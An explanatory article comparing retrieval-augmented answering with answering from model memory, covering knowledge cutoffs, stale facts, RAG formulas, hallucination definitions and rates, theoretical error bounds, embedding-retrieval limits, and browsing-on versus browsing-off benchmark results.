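# Answering factual questions from retrieved documents or from model memory: errors, updates and upkeep

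## How the two designs produce an answer

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developer fits its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers, to a very large body of writing, and the program can then answer questions in ordinary sentences. It can produce an answer in two ways. Free generation, or closed-book answering, uses the weights alone. Retrieval-grounded answering, better known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), first fetches documents relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name RAG, and chat assistants that search the web use later versions of its design.

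One of the questions in that paper, "Who is the President of Peru?", is useful for comparing the two designs because the answer keeps changing. José María Balcázar became interim president on 18 February 2026, the country's eighth president in less than a decade. Keiko Fujimori replaced him on 28 July.

### Free generation

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, usually from among the most probable, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer y to a question x is therefore a product of small steps:

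p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Training sets these probabilities. The model predicts each next token in real text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the token that came next slightly more probable. After training on thousands of articles in which "Balcázar" follows "Peru's president", the model is likely to produce that continuation. Facts stored in the weights this way are called parametric knowledge. The weights contain no entry for Peru that anyone could look up or correct, and the stored facts have no dates attached.

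A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training data end, usually months before its release. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026 with an official cutoff of 30 April, so it was released without data on Peru's change of president five weeks earlier. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives a cutoff of June 2026 for all of the company's current models. Their training data may include reports of the run-off election on 7 June but, if the stated cutoff is right, not of the inauguration. Without documents, the best any of these models can do is name Balcázar and warn that this may have changed, or infer the successor from the election.

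Stated cutoff dates are approximate. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that developers mean different things by the term. Some count only the main training text, while examples of user preferences collected afterwards leak a small amount of newer information, and a model's actual knowledge can extend a few months past the stated date. Asking the model doesn't help. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares developers' dates with the dates that models gave for themselves and the dates that its own questions pointed to. For Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic had stated August 2023, the model gave 2021, and the measured breaks fell in April and August 2023.

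A model's knowledge also fades gradually as its cutoff approaches. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 four-option questions about financial news for each month from January 2023 to September 2026 and asked models to answer them without documents. For each model they fitted a curve with a high plateau, a slope and a low plateau. Claude Haiku 5.5's curve starts to decline in October 2025 and reaches its low plateau in June 2026, the month of its official cutoff. GPT-6 Astra's curve also reaches its low plateau in June 2026, a little after its official cutoff. The timing varies by subject as well. Haiku 5.5 reaches its low plateau in March on market movements but not until August on economic policy and public affairs. These are finance questions, and a curve for heads of state could look different. Still, it would be a mistake to treat everything before a cutoff as equally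 well learned.

A model answering from memory may give an older fact even when its weights hold the newer one. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, using four small open models and 8,746 handovers of offices such as head of state, chief executive and head coach. They kept only the handovers where the model gave the newer holder a reasonable probability when the question included a date. In 4% to 10% of these, depending on the model, it favoured the predecessor when the question had no date. The rate was highest for heads of state, at up to 23.5%. Putting a date before the question recovered the newer name in 61% to 81% of the cases where the model had favoured the predecessor. The researchers suspect that models favour older facts because more text has accumulated about them, but they tested this only indirectly.

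Larger, deployed models show the same pattern, sometimes much more strongly. On 1 July 2025 Vietnam cut its 63 provinces to 34. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) found that at least 20 of 67 models had learned of the reform. When asked plainly which province an old address now belongs to, 14 of the 20 gave the new province alone at most 11% of the time. Adding just a date to the question raised that to as much as 100%. The date's position also mattered. With step-by-step reasoning switched off and today's date in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), 10 of 12 models still named only the old province in 68% to 100% of answers. That follow-up used only 80 addresses and single runs. Still, these results mean that a stale answer about Peru is weak evidence that the model never learned the newer one.

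### Retrieval-grounded answering

The retrieval design requires preparation before anyone asks a question. Software cuts every document in the corpus (the collection the system may draw on) into chunks, which are passages short enough that several fit into the model's input and each covers roughly one topic. Lewis and colleagues cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. A second, smaller model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. The index stores the embeddings in a form that allows fast search.

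The index is stored outside the language model, so an operator can change it without changing the model's weights. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) lists this among the design's main benefits, and Lewis and colleagues demonstrated it by replacing an index of one year's Wikipedia with an index of another year's. On 29 July 2026, an operator could have added ABC News' *Keiko Fujimori is inaugurated as Peru's president following a narrow election victory* (2026) to a news index within minutes of its publication. If nobody adds that article or a similar one, retrieval can't provide a newer answer than the weights can.

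When the question arrives, an encoder also turns it into an embedding. The search then looks for the chunks whose embeddings have the largest dot product with the question's, calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Comparing the question with all 21 million chunks would be slow, so Lewis and colleagues used an approximate method that examines only a fraction of them.

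Text that is similar in meaning to a question does not always answer it. A February report that Balcázar has taken the oath as president of Peru and a July report that Fujimori has done so are about the same thing, and the dot product does not favour the later one. Many systems therefore add a second stage. Some also run an ordinary keyword search and merge the results, which helps with names and numbers. Lewis and colleagues found that keyword search beat their trained retriever on one task, checking claims that were mostly about named people and things, but lost to it on nearly all the others. A reranker model may then re-sort the top few dozen chunks by reading each one together with the question. This is more accurate than comparing two separately computed lists of numbers, but too slow to run on the whole corpus. A rule that prefers recent documents can also rank the July report above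 the February one.

The next step is prompt assembly, in which software combines the surviving chunks, the question and some instructions into a single input. The instructions typically tell the model to rely on the passages, cite them and say so when they contain no answer. A well-designed system also includes each passage's source and date. Without the dates, a model given two passages about different presidents being sworn in has little basis for choosing between them.

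The model then predicts one token after another, as in free generation, but the text before the answer now includes a passage with "Keiko Fujimori" and "Peru's president" in one sentence, which makes her name by far the most likely continuation. The weights still produce every word, so parametric knowledge can still affect the answer. In one of Lewis and colleagues' tests, the system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer.

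The last step is citation. In some systems, the model writes a passage's label after a sentence, predicting it as it does the rest of the text. In others, separate software compares the finished answer with the passages and adds links. Neither method guarantees that the linked passage supports the sentence.

### The 2020 formula and what replaced it

Lewis and colleagues wrote the procedure as a single probability. With x for the question, y for the answer and z for a retrieved passage:

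p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z), summed over the K best passages z

The retriever supplies the first factor, p(z | x), which grows with the exponential of the dot product between the two embeddings, so a better match gets a larger weight. The generator supplies the second factor, the probability that it would write y after reading the question and that one passage. In effect, the generator answers separately from each passage, and the formula averages the results using the retriever's weights. The formula is approximate because it sums over only a few passages (5 or 10 in training) and ignores the millions of others.

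In an invented example, the search returns the July report with weight 0.6, the February report with weight 0.3 and a history of the presidency with weight 0.1. The generator gives "Fujimori" a probability of 0.9 given the July report, 0.05 given the February report and 0.2 given the history. The total for "Fujimori" is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.575. If "Balcázar" gets 0.05, 0.9 and 0.3, its total is 0.33, and the system answers "Fujimori". If the weights of the two news reports were swapped, the system would answer "Balcázar", even with the same passages and the same generator.

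This version, RAG-Sequence, assumes that one passage accounts for the entire answer. A second version, RAG-Token, takes the sum afresh for every token and multiplies the sums together:

p(y | x) ≈ Π Σ p(z | x) · p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁), with the product over the tokens i

A single sentence can then draw on several passages. When the system wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway, it relied mainly on one passage as it began the title *A Farewell to Arms* and on another as it began *The Sun Also Rises*. After the first word of each title, it weighted the passages more evenly. Lewis and colleagues took this as a sign that the generator could finish the titles from its own parameters, and it did complete them without retrieval.

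The retriever and generator were trained together on question-answer pairs, without labels marking the correct passage. Training gave more weight to passages that made the correct answer more probable. The document encoder was kept fixed, because changing it would have required recomputing 21 million embeddings.

Most current systems keep the retriever and generator but no longer sum over passages. They put all the selected passages into one input and generate once, so the model computes p(y | x, z₁, …, z_K). The model can now compare passages, detect that one is older and combine facts from several. However, the weights the retriever assigns to passages have no effect after selection, and if the February and July reports disagree, the language model has to resolve the conflict. Most systems have also dropped joint training. The generator is usually a general-purpose model that the system's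 operator rents and cannot retrain, paired with a retriever from another source; *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) lists several encoders that have replaced the original. The same review still opens its account of RAG with the two formulas above, which remain the usual textbook definition but describe few of the products now called RAG.

### Fixed pipelines, agentic search and whole-corpus input

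The sequence described so far is a fixed pipeline in which the system searches once, using the user's question as the query, and answers from the results. In agentic search, the model controls the process. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic system as a loop with a limited number of steps. At each step, the model chooses whether to search with a query it has written, reason, call another tool, or stop. The result of each action is added to a working memory, which the model uses to choose its next action and to produce the final answer. A system that automatically searches every few words does not meet this definition, because the model does not choose when to search.

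Suppose the first search on Peru returns a March article about President Balcázar and a preview of the June run-off. A fixed pipeline answers "Balcázar". An agent can work out that the run-off would have ended an interim term, search again for the inauguration and find Fujimori. Mishra and colleagues also warn that a mistake at an early step in the agent's loop feeds into every later one.

The agent may also never search. If its weights assign "Balcázar" a high probability, a model with a search tool can answer without using it, which is free generation even though the product offers retrieval. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) note in *AA-Omniscience* that models with a poor sense of what they know may call tools needlessly and ignore them when needed. An evaluation therefore needs to record whether the system searched on each question, because a label such as "with search" only means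 that it could.

A third design skips retrieval and puts the whole corpus in the model's input, so no search can miss the relevant page. Anthropic's current models accept a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words. That is ample for a company handbook or the file of a lawsuit, but not for an encyclopedia. The 2020 Wikipedia index held about 2.1 billion words, some 2,800 times that limit. Even when the corpus fits, the model still has to find the right sentence in it.

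### Factual errors and unsupported claims

An answer based on retrieved documents can go wrong in two ways. A factual error is a statement that is false, whatever the documents contain. An unsupported claim is a statement that the supplied or cited text does not bear out. Bad answers usually have both problems, but either can occur without the other.

A system might retrieve a passage that reports only that Fujimori took office after a narrow victory in the June run-off. It answers that Peru's president is Keiko Fujimori, who sat in Congress from 2006 to 2011, and cites the passage for the whole sentence. The claim about Congress is true, but the passage doesn't mention it. The model most likely filled it in from its weights, and a reader who follows the link cannot check it.

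Suppose the search finds a blog post from election night that wrongly declares her opponent, Roberto Sánchez, the winner. The system answers that Sánchez won the presidency and cites the post. The answer reports its source accurately, but it is false. An evaluation that only compares answers with their sources would give it a full score and would mark down the sentence about Congress, even though that sentence misled no one.

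The word "hallucination" is used for both failures, which causes confusion. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term from machine translation and summarization, where it meant text the source did not support, even if true, to its current use for false statements in general. In their example, a model reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and, when asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call that a hallucination, while one who studies open-domain questions might not. Researchers now also distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which go beyond it. They use "faithfulness" for agreement with the supplied text and "factuality" for agreement with the world. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations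 in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that these schemes overlap and remain unsettled, which makes tests hard to compare.

Liu and colleagues propose that every evaluation state what it takes as the truth, how much of that the model could see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. An answer then counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard. Claims that the standard can neither confirm nor refute are labelled "unknown" and don't count as hallucinations, whereas a strict check against the source would count them all. The two methods can therefore give quite different totals for the same answers.

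### Why hallucination rates do not compare

Two studies that agree on what counts as a wrong answer may still report different error rates because they divide by different totals. The first column of figures below shows a model that is asked 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and 10 wrongly, and abstains on 30 (it declines or says it does not know). The second column shows an invented result for the same model with documents.

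| Measure | 60 right, 10 wrong, 30 abstentions | 85 right, 8 wrong, 7 abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, of all questions | 10% | 8% |
| Wrong answers, of those attempted | 14% | 9% |
| Wrong answers, of those not answered correctly | 25% | 53% |

With documents, the model makes fewer errors and gives many more right answers, but its hallucination rate more than doubles by the last measure. This is because retrieval mostly reduced abstentions, so the denominator shrank much faster than the number of errors. The same 200 responses could therefore support opposite conclusions about whether retrieval reduces false statements.

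The last measure is widely used. It is the official hallucination rate of AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis. Models answer 6,000 difficult questions without documents and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues divide the number of incorrect answers by the total number of incorrect answers, partly correct answers and abstentions. The rate does a good job of showing how a model behaves when it does not have the answer, as they intended, but it is misleading as a measure of how often users receive false answers. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the better rates, 26%, but answered only 16% of the questions correctly. That works out at about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions, more than the 16 it got right.

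The test also reports accuracy and a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The net score is 50 for the first column in the table and 77 for the second. Subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives the percentage of wrong answers. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current edition, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. It must therefore have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, which makes its hallucination rate about 69% by the test's definition. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but that figure doesn't show how many questions it answered. The new edition also dropped questions that had become too easy, and most models' net scores fell even though the models had not changed.

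The error rate also depends on whether you count claims or answers. If a long answer makes 20 claims and one is false, the error rate is 5% by claims and 100% by answers.

Companies' own figures can be even harder to interpret. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reported for Fortune that OpenAI first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% when it announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It changed the figure to 2% a few hours later and had changed it back to 4.2% by the next evening. OpenAI attributed such changes to ordinary noise and to fixes meant to give its best estimate. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that the accompanying technical document barely described the test and did not even give the number of questions.

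## What theory predicts about errors with and without documents

Language models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, but they do badly on the birthdays of people who rarely appear in print. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Theory can explain part of this pattern, and it also gives a condition under which retrieving documents should help.

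### Facts seen once in training

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a lower bound on such errors for an idealised model. They assume that the training documents contain no falsehoods and at most one fact each. The facts are arbitrary and can't be worked out from a rule, such as that a certain Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. They also assume that no claim missing from the training data looks more likely to be true than any other, and that the model is calibrated, which means that claims it generates with a given probability appear in real text about that often, on average. Training a model to predict text pushes it towards calibration.

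The proof starts with a quantity that nobody can observe directly, the share of real text that consists of facts the training data missed. An estimator due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good puts it close to the share of training facts that occur exactly once. If half of the facts collected so far turned up only once, the next one has roughly a 50% chance of being new. A calibrated model has to give unseen claims about as much total probability as real text does. It cannot tell the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. With n training documents, the simplest version of the result is:

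hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 · (number of facts ÷ number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

This holds with at least 99% probability. The last two terms are tiny when the corpus is large and there are many ways to get a fact wrong. If half of all posts about people's lunches appear only once, a calibrated model will get about half of its claims about lunches wrong.

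The bound does not cover facts that appear repeatedly in the training data. Titles of research articles appear on CVs, in indexes and in other papers, so there is no statistical reason that models must invent them, but models have done so. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause. If capacity is the cause, that would justify looking facts up in a database when answering, even one built only from the training data.

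In simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), hallucination rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen only once in training, which supports the main relationship the theory predicts. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the model less calibrated and, in some cases, halved its hallucination rate.

Kalai and Vempala's model generates text without a question. Kalai and colleagues extended the bound to questions, with "I don't know" as a permitted answer. Take N training examples, and let s be the share whose question gets an answer nowhere else in the data. The error rate is then at least

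s − 2/(number of wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

again with 99% probability. Birthdays have 364 wrong dates each. If s is 20% and N is 100 million, the second term costs half a percentage point and the third about 1.5, so a perfectly calibrated model errs on at least 18% of the questions. With only a million examples the third term grows to 12 points, and the guarantee is much weaker. There is little room to improve the bound, because the researchers also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is at most slightly above s.

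This follows from a more general result, that producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Any language model can serve as a classifier if you label a statement "valid" whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. If that classifier mislabels 10% of an equal mix of true statements and random errors, the model's own rate of false statements is at least about 20%, minus some correction terms. The result also covers errors unrelated to rarity, such as miscounting the letters in a word.

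### Abstention, and why models guess anyway

Kalai and Vempala explicitly deny that hallucination is inevitable, although their paper's title suggests it is. A model that always answers "I don't know" never hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues give a less trivial example of a program that uses a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and abstains on everything else. The bound doesn't apply to this program because it is badly calibrated, saying "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in real text. The bound therefore applies to base models, which have only learned to predict text. Developers train these models further before release, and OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated before this extra training and less so after it.

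Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that a model that makes statements outside its training data will hallucinate with high probability, even if it is poorly calibrated. More data alone does not fix this. To avoid hallucinating, the model has to repeat what it has seen or give no answer. The proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which is reasonable for facts like what a stranger ate for lunch, but not for anything a model could infer from what it has read.

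In principle, the extra training could teach a model to abstain whenever it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that models often guess instead because of how tests are graded. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of a birthday can expect 0.1 points from guessing and none from abstaining, so guessing is always the better strategy. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed use this grading.

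"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target, t, in a test's instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% sure. The net score in AA-Omniscience, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, corresponds to a target of 50%.

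The arithmetic is correct. The paper argues, but does not test, that grading is what keeps models guessing, which is a claim about how companies train and select them. The incentive to guess also remains with retrieval, because when a search finds nothing useful, a guess still scores better on average than an abstention.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that better incentives cannot work, because a transformer (the design behind current language models) has no internal state that corresponds to ignorance. That seems too strong, since Kalai and colleagues cite research that found signals of a model's accuracy in its internal activations, and models differ widely in how often they abstain. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two older open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each described 38.8% of the test's entities correctly. Llama hallucinated on 30% and abstained on most of the rest, while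 Gemma hallucinated on 59% and hardly ever abstained.

The drawback of abstention is that questions go unanswered. GPT-5 Mini declined to answer half of the questions in that test. An abstention can also contain errors. *PhantomBench* (2026) examined 64 responses in which models declined to describe something that does not exist, and 17% of them included false information about something related.

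### When retrieval lowers the error rate

With retrieval, a fact that was rare in training can appear in the model's input. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for a model to make errors about a text it is given, since software could check the answer against the text and filter out mistakes. The difficulty is then in the search, which may not find the passage.

Let h be the hit rate, the share of questions for which the fetched text contains the answer. Let e1 be the error rate after a hit, e0 the error rate after a miss, and f the error rate of free generation on the same questions. The error rate with retrieval is the average of e1 and e0, weighted by how often each applies, so retrieval wins if

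h · e1 + (1 − h) · e0 < f

Suppose that e0 is larger than both f and e1, so that answering from the wrong documents is worse than answering from memory. Rearranging gives the break-even hit rate:

h > (e0 − f)/(e0 − e1)

If e0 is no higher than f and e1 is lower than f, retrieval is worthwhile at any hit rate above zero. If both e0 and e1 are higher than f, retrieval is not worthwhile at any hit rate.

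Some obscure facts might have error rates of 40% from memory, 3% after a hit and 60% after a miss (these numbers are invented but plausible). The break-even hit rate is then (60 − 40)/(60 − 3), or about 35%. If the rates for well-known facts are 5%, 3% and 20%, the break-even hit rate is (20 − 5)/(20 − 3), or about 88%. The table gives the error rate with retrieval at several hit rates.

| Hit rate | Obscure facts (40% without documents) | Well-known facts (5% without documents) |
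|---|---|---|
| 20% | 48.6% | 16.6% |
| 50% | 31.5% | 11.5% |
| 70% | 20.1% | 8.1% |
| 90% | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| 100% | 3.0% | 3.0% |

A search engine with a 70% hit rate halves the errors on obscure facts but raises them by more than half on well-known ones. Even a perfect search lowers the error rate on well-known facts by only two percentage points, because the model already makes few errors on them. In practice, error rates vary widely between tests. On the difficult conversations of *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's error rate from about 60% of claims to about 30%.

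These cases favour searching selectively. If half of a product's questions are obscure and half well known, and the hit rate is 70% for both, never searching gives 22.5% errors, always searching gives 14.1%, and searching only for the obscure half gives 12.6%. *BalanceRAG* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which many questions score about the same either way and some are answered correctly only with retrieval. However, selective searching requires the system to identify which questions are obscure to it.

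### What the four quantities hide

The hit rate h depends on whether the corpus contains the answer and whether the search finds it. If the corpus contains the answer to 80% of the questions and the search finds it 85% of the time, h is 68%. A better search engine can raise h to 80% at most, and going higher requires adding documents. Even when the search finds the answer, the fetched text may contain both the July report on Fujimori's inauguration and the February one on Balcázar's, and e1 then depends on how well the model chooses between them.

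Comparing e0 with f can mislead, because they cover different questions. Searches tend to miss on hard questions, which the model might also have got wrong from memory. A fairer comparison splits f into f1, the memory error rate on the questions where the search hits, and f0, the rate where it misses. The reduction in errors from retrieval is then

h · (f1 − e1) − (1 − h) · (e0 − f0)

The first part is the error that good documents repair, and the second is the error that bad ones add. In the obscure case above, where e0 was 60% and f was 40%, the bad documents did no harm if f0 was also 60%, even though e0 was higher than f. For the same reason, the break-even rate is only a rough guide to the value of a better search engine. As the search improves, the set of questions it still misses changes, and so do e0 and e1.

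The formula is hardest to apply when the model abstains. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model on questions about well-known subjects, and it answered 83.7% correctly from memory. When given three true but irrelevant passages and told to answer only from them, the model abstained in all 147 runs. This makes e0 0% if it counts only wrong answers, but 100% if it counts every failure to give the right answer. With e0 at 0%, the formula recommends retrieval however rarely the search succeeds.

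One solution is to penalize abstentions and use average penalties in the formula instead of error rates. Suppose an abstention is a quarter as bad as a wrong answer, the ratio implied by a confidence target of 75%. If the system abstains after every miss in the well-known case, e0 becomes 25% and the break-even hit rate is (25 − 5)/(25 − 3), or about 91%, slightly higher than before. A lawyer who would much rather have no answer than a wrong one should set a smaller penalty for abstention, and would find retrieval worthwhile at a lower hit rate.

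### What a single embedding can return

The hit rate also depends on the geometry of the index. Most systems represent each chunk and each question by one fixed-length embedding and return the k chunks whose embeddings have the highest dot products with the question's embedding. Answering some questions requires several specific documents. For example, answering "Who took office as president of Peru in 2026?" requires a report about Balcázar and another about Fujimori.

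A toy example shows how an embedding can make it impossible to retrieve some pairs of documents without a third. Let each embedding be a single number, and let documents A, B and C have the values 1, 2 and 3. A question with a positive number ranks C first, then B, then A, and a negative number reverses the order. The top two are always B and C or A and B, so no question can return A and C without B.

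More dimensions allow more combinations, and Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a limit on how many. They scale all embeddings to length 1 and require that some question can return every possible set of k documents out of n. They also require a safety margin: every document in the set must outscore every document outside it by at least 2γ. Two questions that return different sets must then lie at least 2γ apart, and only so many points that far apart fit on a sphere. With C(n, k) for the number of possible sets, the number of dimensions d must satisfy

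d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

For a million documents and γ = 0.1, that means embeddings need at least 12 dimensions for pairs, 52 for sets of ten and 3,296 for sets of a thousand. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions, and web-scale search engines mostly use fewer than 1,000. So the theorem is an obstacle to retrieving long lists, but it hardly constrains questions that need one or two passages.

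Later work makes the limit look milder still. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, showed that the best possible margin needs a number of dimensions proportional to k · log(n/k), which grows very slowly with corpus size n. If no minimum margin is required, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for a corpus of any size, or five for pairs (k = 2). But the margins would then be too small to be useful in practice, because the slightest imprecision would scramble the ranking.

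Weller and colleagues also built a dataset, LIMIT, to test real embedding models on many combinations of documents. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing things that an invented person likes, and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes X?". Each question has two correct documents. The correct documents all come from a set of 46, and the questions cover nearly all of the 1,035 possible pairs. Leading embedding models found less than a fifth of the correct documents in their top 100 results. Even when the index held only those 46 documents, the best model found less than 60% of the correct ones in its top two results.

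The theorem cannot explain these failures. The real models had at least 1,024 dimensions, and 12 were enough for the 46 documents when Weller and colleagues adjusted the embeddings directly to fit the answers. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) located the problem in the encoder that turns a question into an embedding. They kept the document embeddings fixed and used the right answers to calculate the best embedding for each question. On nearly all of 20 datasets, including LIMIT, these calculated embeddings found at least 95% of the relevant documents. Real encoders rarely found more than half, even after fine-tuning. On LIMIT, one fine-tuned encoder learned its training questions perfectly but found only 7% of the correct documents for new ones.

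Keyword search nearly solves LIMIT because it in effect gives every word its own dimension, for thousands in total, and the questions use the same words as the documents. It relies on those matching words, so its score fell by 89% when Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the 46 documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". The score of one of the embedding models fell by 39%. Merging the results of keyword and embedding search makes up for some of the weaknesses of each.

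Another approach stores several vectors per document, usually one for each token. For each vector in the question, the system finds the most similar vector in the document, then averages the similarity scores of these matches. If a document mentions forty hobbies, they don't all have to be represented in one vector. Wikum and colleagues fine-tuned a model of this type on LIMIT, and it found 99.8% of the correct documents for new questions.

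*Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) proves that the advantage of multi-vector models doesn't come only from training. The proof uses a family of search problems with m conditions, each of which a document can satisfy in several ways. To rank all the right documents first, single embeddings need a number of dimensions that grows exponentially with m, while the total size of a multi-vector representation grows only as a power of m. The paper also introduces a shopping test with questions of this form, such as a request for something that is red or blue and also cotton or linen. Multi-vector models scored about twice as high as single-vector ones on this test, even after both had the same fine-tuning. However, multi-vector search is slow, and *LEMUR* (2026), which proposes a faster method, attributes the limited use of multi-vector models so far to this slowness.

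A reranker avoids the geometry by reading the question and the documents together. Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 documents and all 1,000 questions in one input, and it answered every question correctly. But on a large corpus, a reranker receives only the documents that the initial search returns, so it cannot recover any that the search missed.

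## Tests of the same model with retrieval on and off

The most direct way to measure what retrieval adds is to ask the same model the same questions with and without documents. In *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021), people who read chatbot conversations found fewer invented facts when the chatbots had a retriever. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2023) compared questions about popular and obscure subjects. Retrieval helped with obscure subjects, but on popular ones it could replace a correct answer from memory with a wrong one, which is the same pattern the break-even formula gives.

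Those models contained much less factual knowledge than later ones. The tests below use models that determine when to search, and the newest, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, date from late 2025.

### Short questions and long answers

SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions, each with one undisputed answer that should not change over time. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, without web access, GPT-5-thinking, the reasoning version of the model released in August 2025, answered 55% of the questions correctly and 40% wrongly, leaving 5% unanswered. Fan and colleagues report that the same model answers 95.1% correctly with web search. Search therefore cut wrong answers from 40% to at most 4.9%, a reduction of at least seven-eighths.

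GPT-4o, an older model, gained even more. It got 44% right without the web, and a version of it built for search got 90%. That was 35 percentage points higher than the newer model scored without search.

The figures with and without search come from separate reports whose settings may have differed, but this is unlikely to explain gaps of 40 points or more. SimpleQA also suits search unusually well, which is a stronger reason for caution. Each question has a short, published answer, and one good page is often enough to find it. The test also leaves little room to measure further improvement, since about 3% of its reference answers are probably wrong and a score of 95% is therefore close to the maximum.

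A model can also give fewer false answers without search by leaving more questions unanswered. Without the web, OpenAI's small reasoning model o4-mini got 24% of the SimpleQA questions right and 75% wrong. Its successor, GPT-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and only 26% wrong, because it left about half of them unanswered. This cut wrong answers by nearly two-thirds but didn't increase right ones, whereas search turned most of GPT-5-thinking's wrong answers into right ones.

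Tests with short questions don't cover most of what people ask chatbots to write, so OpenAI also tested longer answers, using prompts from two public benchmarks. LongFact has prompts for detailed responses about broad concepts or specific things such as people and places, and FActScore has prompts for biographies of notable people. The o3 model listed every factual claim in each response, and a second copy of o3 with web access marked each claim true, false or unsure. The table gives the percentage of claims marked false. The browsing-off and browsing-on figures come from separate OpenAI charts.

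| Prompts | GPT-5-thinking, browsing off | GPT-5-thinking, browsing on | o3, browsing off | o3, browsing on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| LongFact, specific things | 1.4% | 0.8% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| FActScore, biographies | 3.7% | 1.0% | 24.2% | 5.7% |

Browsing reduced the error rate in all six comparisons, and by about three-quarters on biographies. On concepts, GPT-5-thinking made so few errors without browsing that browsing removed only four false claims in a thousand, which is too small a difference to trust given how the grading worked. When OpenAI checked a similar automatic grader against people, they agreed on 75% of claims, although OpenAI mostly sided with the grader when it reviewed the disagreements. The grader also searched the same web as the model, so both could accept the same error from a popular page, which would make browsing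 look better than it is.

More reasoning may provide some of the benefit of browsing. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives error rates of 1.0%, 1.2% and 2.8% on the same three sets of prompts, without tools and with reasoning effort set to high. The rate on biographies is about a third of the way from the browsing-off rate to the browsing-on rate. These are separate runs, so some of the difference could be chance.

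Without documents, GPT-5-thinking was wrong on 40% of SimpleQA questions but on only 1% to 4% of the claims in its long answers. This difference is larger than the effect of browsing on the long answers. A model writing a biography can leave out facts it does not know, whereas a SimpleQA question requires one particular fact. Search may therefore make almost no difference to a product whose users ask for summaries of familiar subjects, but greatly improve one whose users want a specific date or name, even though both run the same model.

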